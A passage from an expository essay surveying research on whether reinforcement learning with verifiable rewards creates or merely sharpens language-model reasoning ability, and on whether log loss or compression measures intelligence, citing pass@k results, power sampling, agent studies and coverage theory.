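where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $A$ is how much better the reward for $y$ was than expected, and $K$ is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. $K$ is positive when the same parameter change would make both answers more probable, and negative when a change that helps one hurts the other. In their runs, learning to solve some problems made correct solutions to others less probable on average. They call this *negative interference*, and in their tests it correlated strongly with the fall in pass@k.

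Reinforcement learning can't easily undo the damage, because the model learns only from answers it samples. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 8 answers, there is a 92% chance that none is right, which leaves no correct answer to reinforce. If it solves a problem half the time, the 8 answers almost always include both right and wrong ones. Most of the training signal therefore comes from problems that are already fairly easy for the model, and interference from them can make the hard problems even harder.

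The formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty predicts that correct answers become more probable, but it treats every prompt separately and so leaves out interference between them. Some of the decline in the probability of correct answers may also come from the model settling on one way to write each solution, which would not by itself make a problem unsolvable. However, the fall in pass@256 shows that the model now fails in all 256 attempts on some problems it could solve before.

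Neither loss seems unavoidable in reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues propose training only on problems the model rarely solves, with a KL term to preserve what it could already do. With this method, pass@k at large $k$ rose throughout training for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, whereas it fell with ordinary GRPO.

### Sharpening a base model without training

If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, sharpening it by other means should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without training. They sampled answers from the *power distribution*, in which the probability of each complete answer is proportional to its probability under the base model raised to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1.

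Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power, but one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B, and that A has only one continuation while B has two equally probable ones. The table compares a temperature of 0.25 with the power distribution for $\alpha$ = 4.

| Answer | Base model | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and its only continuation | 40% | 16% | 61% |
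| B and its first continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| B and its second continuation | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The most probable complete answer begins with A. Low temperature makes it rarer, because the choice between A and B depends only on their totals of 40% and 60%. The power distribution makes it more common. For a first token $t$ followed by a continuation $s$, the two weights are

$$\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_s p(t,s)\Big)^{\alpha}\qquad\text{power distribution: }\sum_s p(t,s)^{\alpha}$$

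*Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) cites a result by Ji and colleagues that the power distribution equals the low-temperature one multiplied by a factor for the quality of the possible continuations. In the example, the factor is 1 for A and $0.5^4+0.5^4$, or 0.125, for B. The power distribution therefore penalises a token in advance if it leaves the model with many mediocre ways to continue. This could help with reasoning, where an early choice can commit the model to a bad approach.

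Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that avoids having to add up the probabilities of all possible answers, which is infeasible. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites everything after a randomly chosen position. The algorithm compares the two versions and tends to keep the one with the higher probability under the power distribution, after correcting for how likely the model was to propose each one. It repeats this several times before the model extends the answer by another block. The method needs no checker or training data, but it generates many times as much text as ordinary sampling.

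By the formula for $\pi^*$, power sampling has the same effect as rewarding each answer with its own log-probability under the base model. The optimal model for that reward is the base distribution raised to the power $1+1/b$, so $\alpha = 4$ corresponds to a penalty weight of $b = 1/3$. Power sampling therefore favours answers that are more probable under the base model, whether or not they are correct, and can help only when more probable answers are also more often correct.

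Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO-trained models on MATH500 and beat them on programming and general questions. It also kept the variety that the trained models had lost. The programming comparison is less fair than the math one because the GRPO models were trained on math problems.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains with other models. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens per answer and averaged the sampled results over eight runs.

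| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MATH500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, MATH500 | 76.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 46.2% | 46.8% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
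| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling helped a little on MATH500 but not consistently on the harder AIME problems. On AIME, it also made the 4B model more likely to repeat itself or reach the length limit before answering. Sharpening alone therefore doesn't explain what RLVR did for these models. A better sampler might help more, since Metropolis–Hastings only approximates the power distribution and converges slowly on long answers.

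Zhang and colleagues then tested how much help the base model needs from the RLVR model. They ran Qwen3 4B Base and its RLVR version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the RLVR model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The RLVR model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy rose from 10.0% for the base model to 18.4%, a gain 90.5% as large as the one from RLVR itself.

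The RLVR model nearly always began its responses with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin the same way and then let it continue on its own, it solved 13.2% of the problems, achieving about a third of the full gain. The later substitutions mattered more, but the tokens had to come from the RLVR model. With the base model's own most probable token at the same positions, accuracy was only 14.7%.

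These results partly support both views. The base model can write 96% of a good solution, so most of the skill was there before RLVR. But at the few positions where the solution takes a different course, the RLVR model makes choices that the base model usually wouldn't, and making the base model favor its most likely choices more strongly doesn't reproduce them. The mixture also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RLVR model, so a model can make good choices at a few points without losing the base model's variety everywhere else.

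### The case that reinforcement learning creates ability

Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce models that solve problems the base model does not. Nguyen and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the view that coverage shrinks because RLVR runs are too short and because pretraining has over-specialised the models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a claim similar to *ProRL*'s for training on a curriculum of problems.

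The length of training can't be the whole answer, because in the math runs by Yue and Nguyen and their colleagues, the models could solve fewer problems the longer they trained. But those runs lasted hundreds of steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model. A wider range of problems, or more attempts at the hard ones, may matter as much as the number of steps.

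Another argument, made by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, is that reinforcement learning teaches new skills by composing old ones. For example, a model might be able to reverse a word and to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fail to do both in sequence, which would turn "cat" into "ubd". If useful combinations are rare in the base model's output, finding them and making them reliable is a large part of what people mean by learning. A supporter of the elicitation view can reply that both parts came from earlier training, but every computer program is a combination of a few basic instructions, and nobody would say that a processor could already do everything its future programs will do.

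A more general objection to pass@k at large $k$ is that it can count a problem as solvable by a model that almost always fails at it. Suppose a solution requires ten choices and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each choice to 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time. The base model would probably still pass at $k = 1{,}000$, even though only the trained model can solve the problem by any ordinary standard. A user with a reliable checker could find the base model's one good answer among a thousand, but a user without one could not recognise it.

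Yue and colleagues accept part of this, saying that they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to judge its practical usefulness. But language models give every possible text a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts any model would solve any problem that has a written answer. Whether reinforcement learning "adds" a problem to the solvable set therefore depends on how many attempts the researcher chooses to allow, and a result at $k$ = 256 can change at $k$ = 10,000.

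Post-training can add solutions that come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math 7B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned version did better than the base model at every $k$ tested. This is a counterexample to a broad reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but it doesn't support the creation view of reinforcement learning, since the new patterns came from DeepSeek-R1.

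### Agents with tools

Most of this evidence comes from problems a model answers in a single response. An agent that searches the web or runs code gets new information after each action, so what it can do also depends on how many actions it may take. Two 2026 studies compared agents before and after reinforcement learning, and in both the trained agent still did better when the agents were given many attempts.

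Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct to answer questions by searching a set of ten paragraphs. The hardest were *bridge questions*, such as the nationality of a film's director, in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the starting model solved 77 of 100 bridge questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. On a single attempt, the trained model did slightly worse (33.5% vs. 36.3%). This reverses the usual pattern in math, and they conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

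The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had not, and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. A model that gets a question right 1% of the time also has a 53% chance of missing it in all 64 attempts, so the starting model may already have been able to solve the five gained questions occasionally.

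Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning is stronger. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the starting model on expert solutions to the same 200 training problems, and it solved only 73 bridge questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned copy missed, while the fine-tuned copy solved one that the other model missed. Such a split would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned copy averaged 15 distinct search sequences per question, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Zhai and colleagues present their result as evidence for new abilities, but their explanation is close to the elicitation view: reinforcement learning reweights strategies that the starting model already used.

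In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage. They trained agents with GRPO and tested them on multi-turn programming, tool calls, database queries and FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the player crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. With only a few turns per attempt, however, their lead shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

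To find out why, they put Qwen3 4B and its trained version in the same situations and scored each model's next action. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the puzzle situations. When they inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%, and the trained model went on to complete the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. Reinforcement learning had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors. Recovery takes extra turns, which is why the advantage depended on having enough of them. It matters most in long tasks, where unrepaired errors compound.

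Zhu and colleagues also compared log losses on command-line tasks. The starting model needed an average of 12.2 nats to encode one of the trained model's actions and 10.3 to encode one of its own, so no single action was very unusual. Over a whole successful run, including the reasoning, the trained model needed about 228 fewer nats than the starting model. A per-token average can hide this gap because each step is plausible, even though the starting model would almost never produce the whole sequence. But some of the 228 nats must come from the wording of the reasoning, and the starting model could sometimes succeed with different words.

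The trained model also encoded the starting model's successful runs in 26 fewer nats than the starting model did. Training for reward had made it better at compressing good solutions that it had not written, as the formula for the optimal model predicts.

The evidence on agents is thin. These experiments used small models, with 7 billion parameters in one study and 4 billion in the detailed tests of the other. Both models had already been post-trained. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct had been instruction-tuned, and Qwen3 4B is Alibaba's name for the post-trained version, although Zhu and colleagues call it a base model. The results therefore show what further reinforcement learning adds to a post-trained model. Developers of frontier agents do not appear to have published comparable tests.

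### How few bits can change behaviour

Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives a model very little information to learn from. Toby Ord estimates the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, each token of text can reveal at most about 16 bits, the information needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Ord puts the practical figure at about 3 bits, because the model can already predict much of the text for most of its training.

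In reinforcement learning, the model receives a success-or-failure result only after finishing a whole attempt, or *episode*. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the result carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% it carries 0.08. An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens per episode, the maximum is about 3 million times less than in pretraining.

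In the longest run by Yue and colleagues in the table above, the model gave 8 answers to each of 128 problems per step for 450 steps, so the checker returned about 460,000 verdicts. That is at most 58 kilobytes of feedback, less than the text of a short book. Accuracy rose from 9.9% to 42.5% on the training problems and from 10.2% to 28.3% on new problems from the same collection.

A little feedback can have a large effect because choosing a solution takes far fewer bits than describing it. A good solution may take hundreds of bits to write out, but if the base model already produces one in every 1,000 attempts, making it nearly certain takes about 10 bits. The model also uses the same parameters for every problem, so it doesn't need those bits again each time. A habit such as checking a result, or starting with "Alright", can improve thousands of answers at once. Ord points out that bits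 also differ in value. Whether a solution worked is nearly always worth knowing, while much of the information in web text is the exact wording of careless comments.

This arithmetic fits the elicitation view well, but it doesn't rule out the creation view. DeepMind's systems learned Go and Atari games by reinforcement learning from scratch and became superhuman with no pretrained ability to elicit. They played a vast number of games, so small gains in information added up. Yue and colleagues argue that language is different because there are so many possible texts that random exploration would almost never earn a reward. A language model needs its pretraining to find any good answers, and this dependence keeps it close to what it could already do.

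Ord guesses that reinforcement learning gives a model depth in the skills it trains on, but little of the breadth that pretraining provides. If so, further gains should be increasingly limited to the subjects developers choose to train. In one small result consistent with this, an agent that Zhai and colleagues trained to search for answers solved 84 of 100 math problems when given 64 attempts at each, the same number as before the training.

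## Is log loss a measure of intelligence?

Post-training is a problem for the view that compression is intelligence. We can write the objection as an argument:

1. If one system compresses text better than another, it is more intelligent.
2. Post-training makes a model compress text worse.
3. Post-training makes a model more intelligent, as measured by the tasks it can do.
4. Therefore, better compression doesn't always mean more intelligence.

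The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the first premise has to deny one of the other two.

The perplexity gap is strong evidence that post-training worsens compression, and the same effect appears in a larger model. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured how well open models compress a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers. By its formula, the base version of Seed-OSS 36B, a ByteDance model, needs 2.61 bits per token and the Instruct version needs 3.20. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B, whose tokens cover almost the same amount of text, needs 3.08. By the first premise, then, a 36-billion-parameter assistant ranks below a base model less than a tenth of its size.

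It is easier to deny that post-training makes a model more intelligent. On the elicitation view, the base model already had the ability and post-training only made it reliable. One reason Huang and colleagues mention for testing only base models is a similar belief, that models acquire their intelligence in pretraining and keep roughly the same amount afterwards. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence by the goals an agent achieves, and an agent that succeeds nine times in ten achieves more than one that succeeds once in a hundred. Someone who accepts their definition must weaken the first premise instead.

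### What "compression is intelligence" could mean

The first premise is that, of any two systems, the one that compresses better is more intelligent. Post-training refutes this premise, because a claim about every pair of systems is false if even one pair is an exception.

A more modest claim is that compression ranks base models by intelligence. This claim doesn't cover chat models, so the results of post-training aren't direct evidence for or against it. The relevant evidence comes from comparing many base models.

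Another view is that a system must predict well to be intelligent, but that prediction alone isn't enough. Larsen (2025) takes this position in *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression*, pointing out that models with the same loss can have very different internal representations, only some of which support reasoning. Post-training doesn't refute this view, since every chat model in this comparison first learned to predict text. But it does show that a finished model can lose much of its skill at predicting text and still be good at tasks. So if prediction is necessary, it is necessary for building the model, or in some internal form that the log loss of its output doesn't measure.

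The final claim is that a perfect predictor combined with a perfect planner would be as intelligent as any agent could be. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has this structure. It predicts by considering every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Post-training doesn't refute this claim either, because AIXI needs the planner as well as the predictor, and it has to predict the results of its own actions. Log loss on news stories measures only how well a model predicts text written by other people.

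We also can't rank imperfect agents from a claim about the ideal one. Suppose one agent predicts the results of its actions correctly 90% of the time but acts at random, while another predicts correctly 80% of the time and takes the action that looks best. The second agent will usually achieve more. Post-training may similarly make a model's predictions somewhat worse but help it use them much better.

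### How well compression ranks base models

The best evidence that base models can be ranked by compression comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematics. For each area, they collected around 100 million characters of recent text: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They then compared each model's bits per character on that text with its average benchmark score in the area.

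The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so a straight line accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in scores. Across the three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points. The models came from many developers and differed in tokenizer, architecture and training data, which makes the result more impressive than a similar line through several sizes of one model.

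The strength of the correlation depended on the text being compressed. It was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. MMLU, which draws on exams and textbooks, had a correlation of −0.89 with compression of web pages and −0.93 with compression of textbooks. So the result supports ranking models by how well they compress relevant text, which requires a judgment about what text is relevant.

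There are other reasons for caution. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently seen benchmark questions during pretraining and scored higher than their compression predicted. They scored MMLU by comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers, which is close to measuring log loss a second time. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the correlation also held for programming problems, which require working code. More training and more parameters improve both compression and benchmark scores, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. An error of 3 points is small across the whole range of models but could reverse the order of two similar ones.

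Huang and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because these are no longer general-purpose compressors. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means that their title, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, is a broader claim than they tested.

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. This was partly because base models often wrote placeholders or text from which the test program could extract no code. StarCoder2 3B gave 136 such empty answers on one set of Python problems. The researchers therefore fine-tuned every model briefly on 4,995 examples in the right format, which reduced StarCoder2's empty answers to one. They also tested more programming languages and more kinds of task, including repairing and explaining code.

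After these changes, the logarithm of the average score fell on a straight line against bits per character, with a correlation of −0.956. This means that equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor. If one reduction raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next two raise it to 45% and then 67.5%. Another would give 101%, so the curve must flatten somewhere. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They prefer the logarithmic fit because its typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a linear fit. However, the first error appears to be in units of log score and the second in units of score, which would make them hard to compare.

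The fit was worse for single tasks than for the average, and worse for SQL, a database language, than for Python. One multi-language benchmark did not fit the curve at all, partly because some models filled their answers with repetition and meaningless characters. Bits per character is therefore a fair guide to a base model's general ability to program, but a poor one to any particular skill.

### Compression leaderboards

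Several public leaderboards now rank base models by compression. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* uses text from the previous week or two, so no released model can have trained on it. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, averaged over 14 kinds of text. Google's Gemma 4 31B leads with 6.29%. Further down, three very different models have nearly the same score.

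| Base model | Average | Python code | Mathematics papers | BBC news | Wikipedia, not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.08 | 5.68 | 6.73 | 8.09 | 7.53 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 7.08 | 5.57 | 6.53 | 8.15 | 9.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.10 | 5.34 | 6.50 | 8.71 | 8.08 |

Qwen3 is the best of the three at compressing code and mathematics and the worst at news. OLMo has four times as many parameters as the other two but compresses Wikipedia articles in other languages badly. Without those articles, its average would be 6.92 and Llama's 7.04. The ranking therefore depends on how much weight each kind of text gets, and compression theory doesn't determine those weights. Larsen, who runs a similar leaderboard centred on Danish, warns readers not to rely on its average column for the same reason.

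Yuan and colleagues rank models by *information capacity*, which is the compression a model achieves divided by the logarithm of the computation it needs. Their leaderboard covers 52 models. The Llama 3 family came second of 11 families on code and last on Chinese web pages. The measure had a correlation above 0.98 with the amount of text that fits into one token, so much of what it measures is the tokenizer rather than intelligence.

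They also make a more useful comparison, between two base versions of Seed-OSS 36B that ByteDance released, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without. The instruction data improved some benchmark scores but, by the formula for information capacity, increased the loss by only about 0.002 bits per token. Full post-training then added nearly 0.6 bits per token. Even among base models, benchmark scores can change with almost no change in compression.

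### Equal log loss, unequal success

Log loss is an average, and two models can reach the same average in very different ways. Suppose a test has ten questions with one right answer each. Model A gives every right answer a probability of 0.1, so its log loss is 2.30 nats per question. Model B gives nine of the right answers a probability of 0.9 and the tenth about 3 in ten billion. Its log loss is also 2.30 nats per question, because the nine answers add 0.95 nats to its total and the tenth adds 22.1.

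| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Questions solved with one sample | 10% | 81% |
| Questions solved with fifty samples | 99.5% | 90% |

B is much better for a user who wants one answer, while A is better for a user who can check fifty and keep a right one. Log loss doesn't distinguish the two models, and it can even be lower for the one that suits the user less. If B gave the tenth answer a probability of one in a billion, its log loss would fall to 2.17, below A's, but fifty samples from B would still solve only 90% of the questions.

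Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that does distinguish them. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data, or of good responses to a task, and $Q$ the model. The *coverage profile* is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile at $N$ is the share of responses to which the model gives a probability at least $N$ times too low, so a low value means good coverage. For $N=5$, it is 100% for A and 10% for B. For $N=50$, it is 0% for A and still 10% for B. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which the model's probability is too low. The coverage profile shows how that factor is distributed, including how often it is extremely high.

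*Best-of-N sampling* means drawing $N$ responses and keeping the one that scores highest on some reward. If a good response has a probability of 1/50, a model needs around 50 samples to find it, but if the probability is 3 in ten billion, no practical number of samples is enough. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They show that with a number of samples proportional to $N$, the shortfall in success is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Reinforcement learning also depends on coverage, because it can reinforce only the responses the model samples. The theory is less complete here, and Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

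Low log loss does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\log N-1}$$

In the example, each question has one right answer, so the KL divergence equals the log loss of 2.30. For $N=50$ the bound is 79%, while the true values are 0% and 10%. The bound becomes useless for long responses because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token comes to 25 nats over a 500-token solution, and $N$ would then have to be more than $10^{100}$ to bring the bound down to 10%.

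Coverage is usually much better than this bound suggests. Suppose one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind and the training set has 500 responses. There is a 61% chance that the training set contains no rare response. If it contains none, a model that matches the training data exactly gives the rare kind a probability of zero. Its log loss on new data is infinite, but it covers all but one response in 1,000.

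Training on log loss keeps such failures rare because the logarithm penalises them heavily. Each training response that the model makes 100 times too improbable adds 4.6 nats to the loss. The model can't easily offset this elsewhere, because the chance of drawing a response that it makes 100 times too *probable* is at most 1%. A model with a low training loss can therefore have missed only a few of the training responses. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve faster than log loss as the amount of data grows, and that this guarantee doesn't weaken as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution, and a task benefits only if the training data contains good responses to it.

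Chen and colleagues also trained small models on a graph reasoning problem. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and when the number of samples was large, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. So next-token training improves coverage in general, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one to post-train. Nobody can compute the coverage profile for ordinary text, because the true distribution is unknown, so they propose choosing between checkpoints with a tournament that estimates which has better coverage.

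### People are poor at predicting tokens

Humans, like post-trained models, are a counterexample to a universal ranking. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guess each next token. Across 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo 125M, a tiny model even then, did better than every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

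Some of the gap comes from the format. People don't naturally think in tokens, and the gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. A single best guess also leaves out the probabilities a person would give to other tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people saw the start of a text with two candidate tokens and gave the probability that each was the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate human perplexity and found it worse than GPT-2 Large's. Their method tends to underestimate perplexity, so the true human figure was probably higher than their estimate.

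An earlier, widely cited estimate put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 compared with 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues reject it because it came from asking people how human some sentences looked, fitting a curve to the ratings and perplexities of a few weak models, and extending that curve far beyond them.

If log loss ranked every system by intelligence, GPT-Neo 125M would be more intelligent than every player, although far larger models of the time were still considered worse than people at answering questions and writing code. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that language models may win because they store more general knowledge than a person does. Knowing the name of a football club's goalkeeper lowers log loss on web text, and so does knowing how often journalists use it. Defenders of log loss as a measure of intelligence can therefore say that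 people reason better and merely know fewer facts, but they would be conceding that log loss mixes knowledge with reasoning and that a system can achieve a lower log loss through knowledge alone.

The comparison also limits the claim that prediction is a necessary resource, because people manage well without being good at predicting web text. They may still depend on predicting other things, such as where a ball will land or how a friend will react, but log loss on text doesn't measure those predictions.

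### Is the loss measured on the wrong text?

Defenders of the compression thesis have several replies to the objection from post-training. One is that news stories and web pages are the wrong test for a chat model. If we measured log loss on good solutions and helpful answers, the post-trained model might compress better than the base model. The theory of reward with a KL penalty predicts this, and in the agent experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a trained model encoded the starting model's successful runs in fewer nats. The weaker correlations that Huang and colleagues found with mismatched text also support this reply.

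Log loss on ordinary text also gives little weight to the tokens that matter most for a task. Suppose a model needs 2,500 bits to encode a 1,000-token passage of mathematics, and ten of the tokens contain the decisive steps. A model that gives each of those ten a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/8 saves 20 bits, less than 1% of the total. A second model could save the same 20 bits by predicting the author's punctuation and stock phrases slightly better, but the first would probably be much better at mathematics.

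However, choosing better text doesn't fully fix the ranking of models by log loss. Li and colleagues found that RLHF models predicted even chat and instruction data worse than their base models did. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the reference answers to the test problems were about as relevant as text can be. Yet models trained with log-probability rewards and models trained with right-or-wrong rewards had similar scores with greedy decoding but very different perplexities on those answers.

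The reply also risks becoming empty. A model that gives high probability to correct answers will, by definition, often answer correctly when it samples. If the defender can choose the text after seeing which model does better, and picks only correct answers, then compression measures the same thing as the task score. The original thesis was interesting because it linked ability to the prediction of text that nobody had selected to make the link hold.

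### Does post-training redirect what compression built?

A second reply is that the model gained its knowledge of the world by learning to predict text, and post-training only changes how it uses that knowledge. On this view, compression made the chat model intelligent, even though it no longer compresses as well.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports this. It measures how much information is needed to adapt a model to a task by the size, in bits, of the program required. Pretrained models could reach much higher scores than randomly initialised ones. Post-training raised the mathematics score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%. It also greatly reduced the size of the program needed for a strong score. For post-trained models, programs larger than about 10,000 bits,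 little more than a kilobyte, hardly improved the score. This fits the idea that the ability was already in the base model but hard to reach. However, SmolLM3's post-training included the training data for both benchmarks, which probably explains part of the improvement.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that independent reinforcement learning runs from the same base model improved on many of the same problems, and that the set of improved problems depended on the base model. This suggests that post-training builds at least partly on abilities the base model already has.

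The reply plausibly explains where much of a chat model's competence comes from, and it lets us keep the claim that prediction is a necessary resource, but it doesn't support the universal ranking. If post-training can redirect a model's knowledge so that it does more tasks while its log loss rises, then the finished model's log loss doesn't measure what it can do, though its base model's log loss might.

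### Does base-model loss predict scores after post-training?

The most practical reply is to measure the base model's loss and use it to forecast how good the post-trained model will be. The fine-tuned code models are mild evidence for this approach, since brief training on format brought their scores closer to those predicted from compression.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, using chess, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in ordinary people's online games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was right and 0 otherwise. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss was a good predictor of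 how many puzzles a model solved on a single attempt. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence for the forecast, partly because the loss measured how well a model predicted amateurs' moves, while the puzzles required the single best move. But all the models shared one design and one source of data, and the forecast worked less well for repeated attempts. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning improved the larger models little or not at all, and more pretraining was often the better use of computation. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, where versions pretrained on more mathematical text, from 10 billion up to 200 billion tokens, scored higher after reinforcement learning and improved faster. They compared stages of one training run, so they couldn't separate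 the effect of lower loss from that of more data.

Other studies find cases where the forecast fails. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, reviews several of them. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that language models with similar pretraining loss could differ substantially after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged pretraining could make a model worse after fine-tuning. In robot learning, He and colleagues (2021) showed that choosing the version of a controller with the lowest loss on held-out data could give a substantially worse controller than choosing by how well each version performed the task. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) notes that lower perplexity often goes with better results after fine-tuning, but cites doubts about whether this holds for tasks with very long outputs and for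 learning from many examples in the prompt.

These findings are compatible if loss predicts later performance only under restricted conditions. When developers keep the architecture and data fixed and add computation, loss and later performance tend to improve together. When models differ in architecture or data, or when pretraining has gone on very long, two models can have the same loss and respond differently to further training. Most decisions that developers would like to base on the prediction, such as which data to use, fall under the second case.

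Coverage, measured by pass@k, may predict performance after reinforcement learning better than loss does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning from many checkpoints of one model's pretraining. Checkpoints with higher pass@k on math problems generally had higher pass@k after reinforcement learning too. *Beyond Validation Loss* cites Kang and colleagues (2026), who similarly found that pass@k with many attempts predicted performance after reinforcement learning better than the score after supervised fine-tuning did. However, pass@k requires problems with checkable answers, whereas log loss requires only text. It is also less surprising for one task score to predict another than for log loss to predict a task score.

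Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct share a base model, and so have the same base-model loss, but they score differently on hard science questions. Even a perfect forecast from the base model would leave out such differences, because they arise later.
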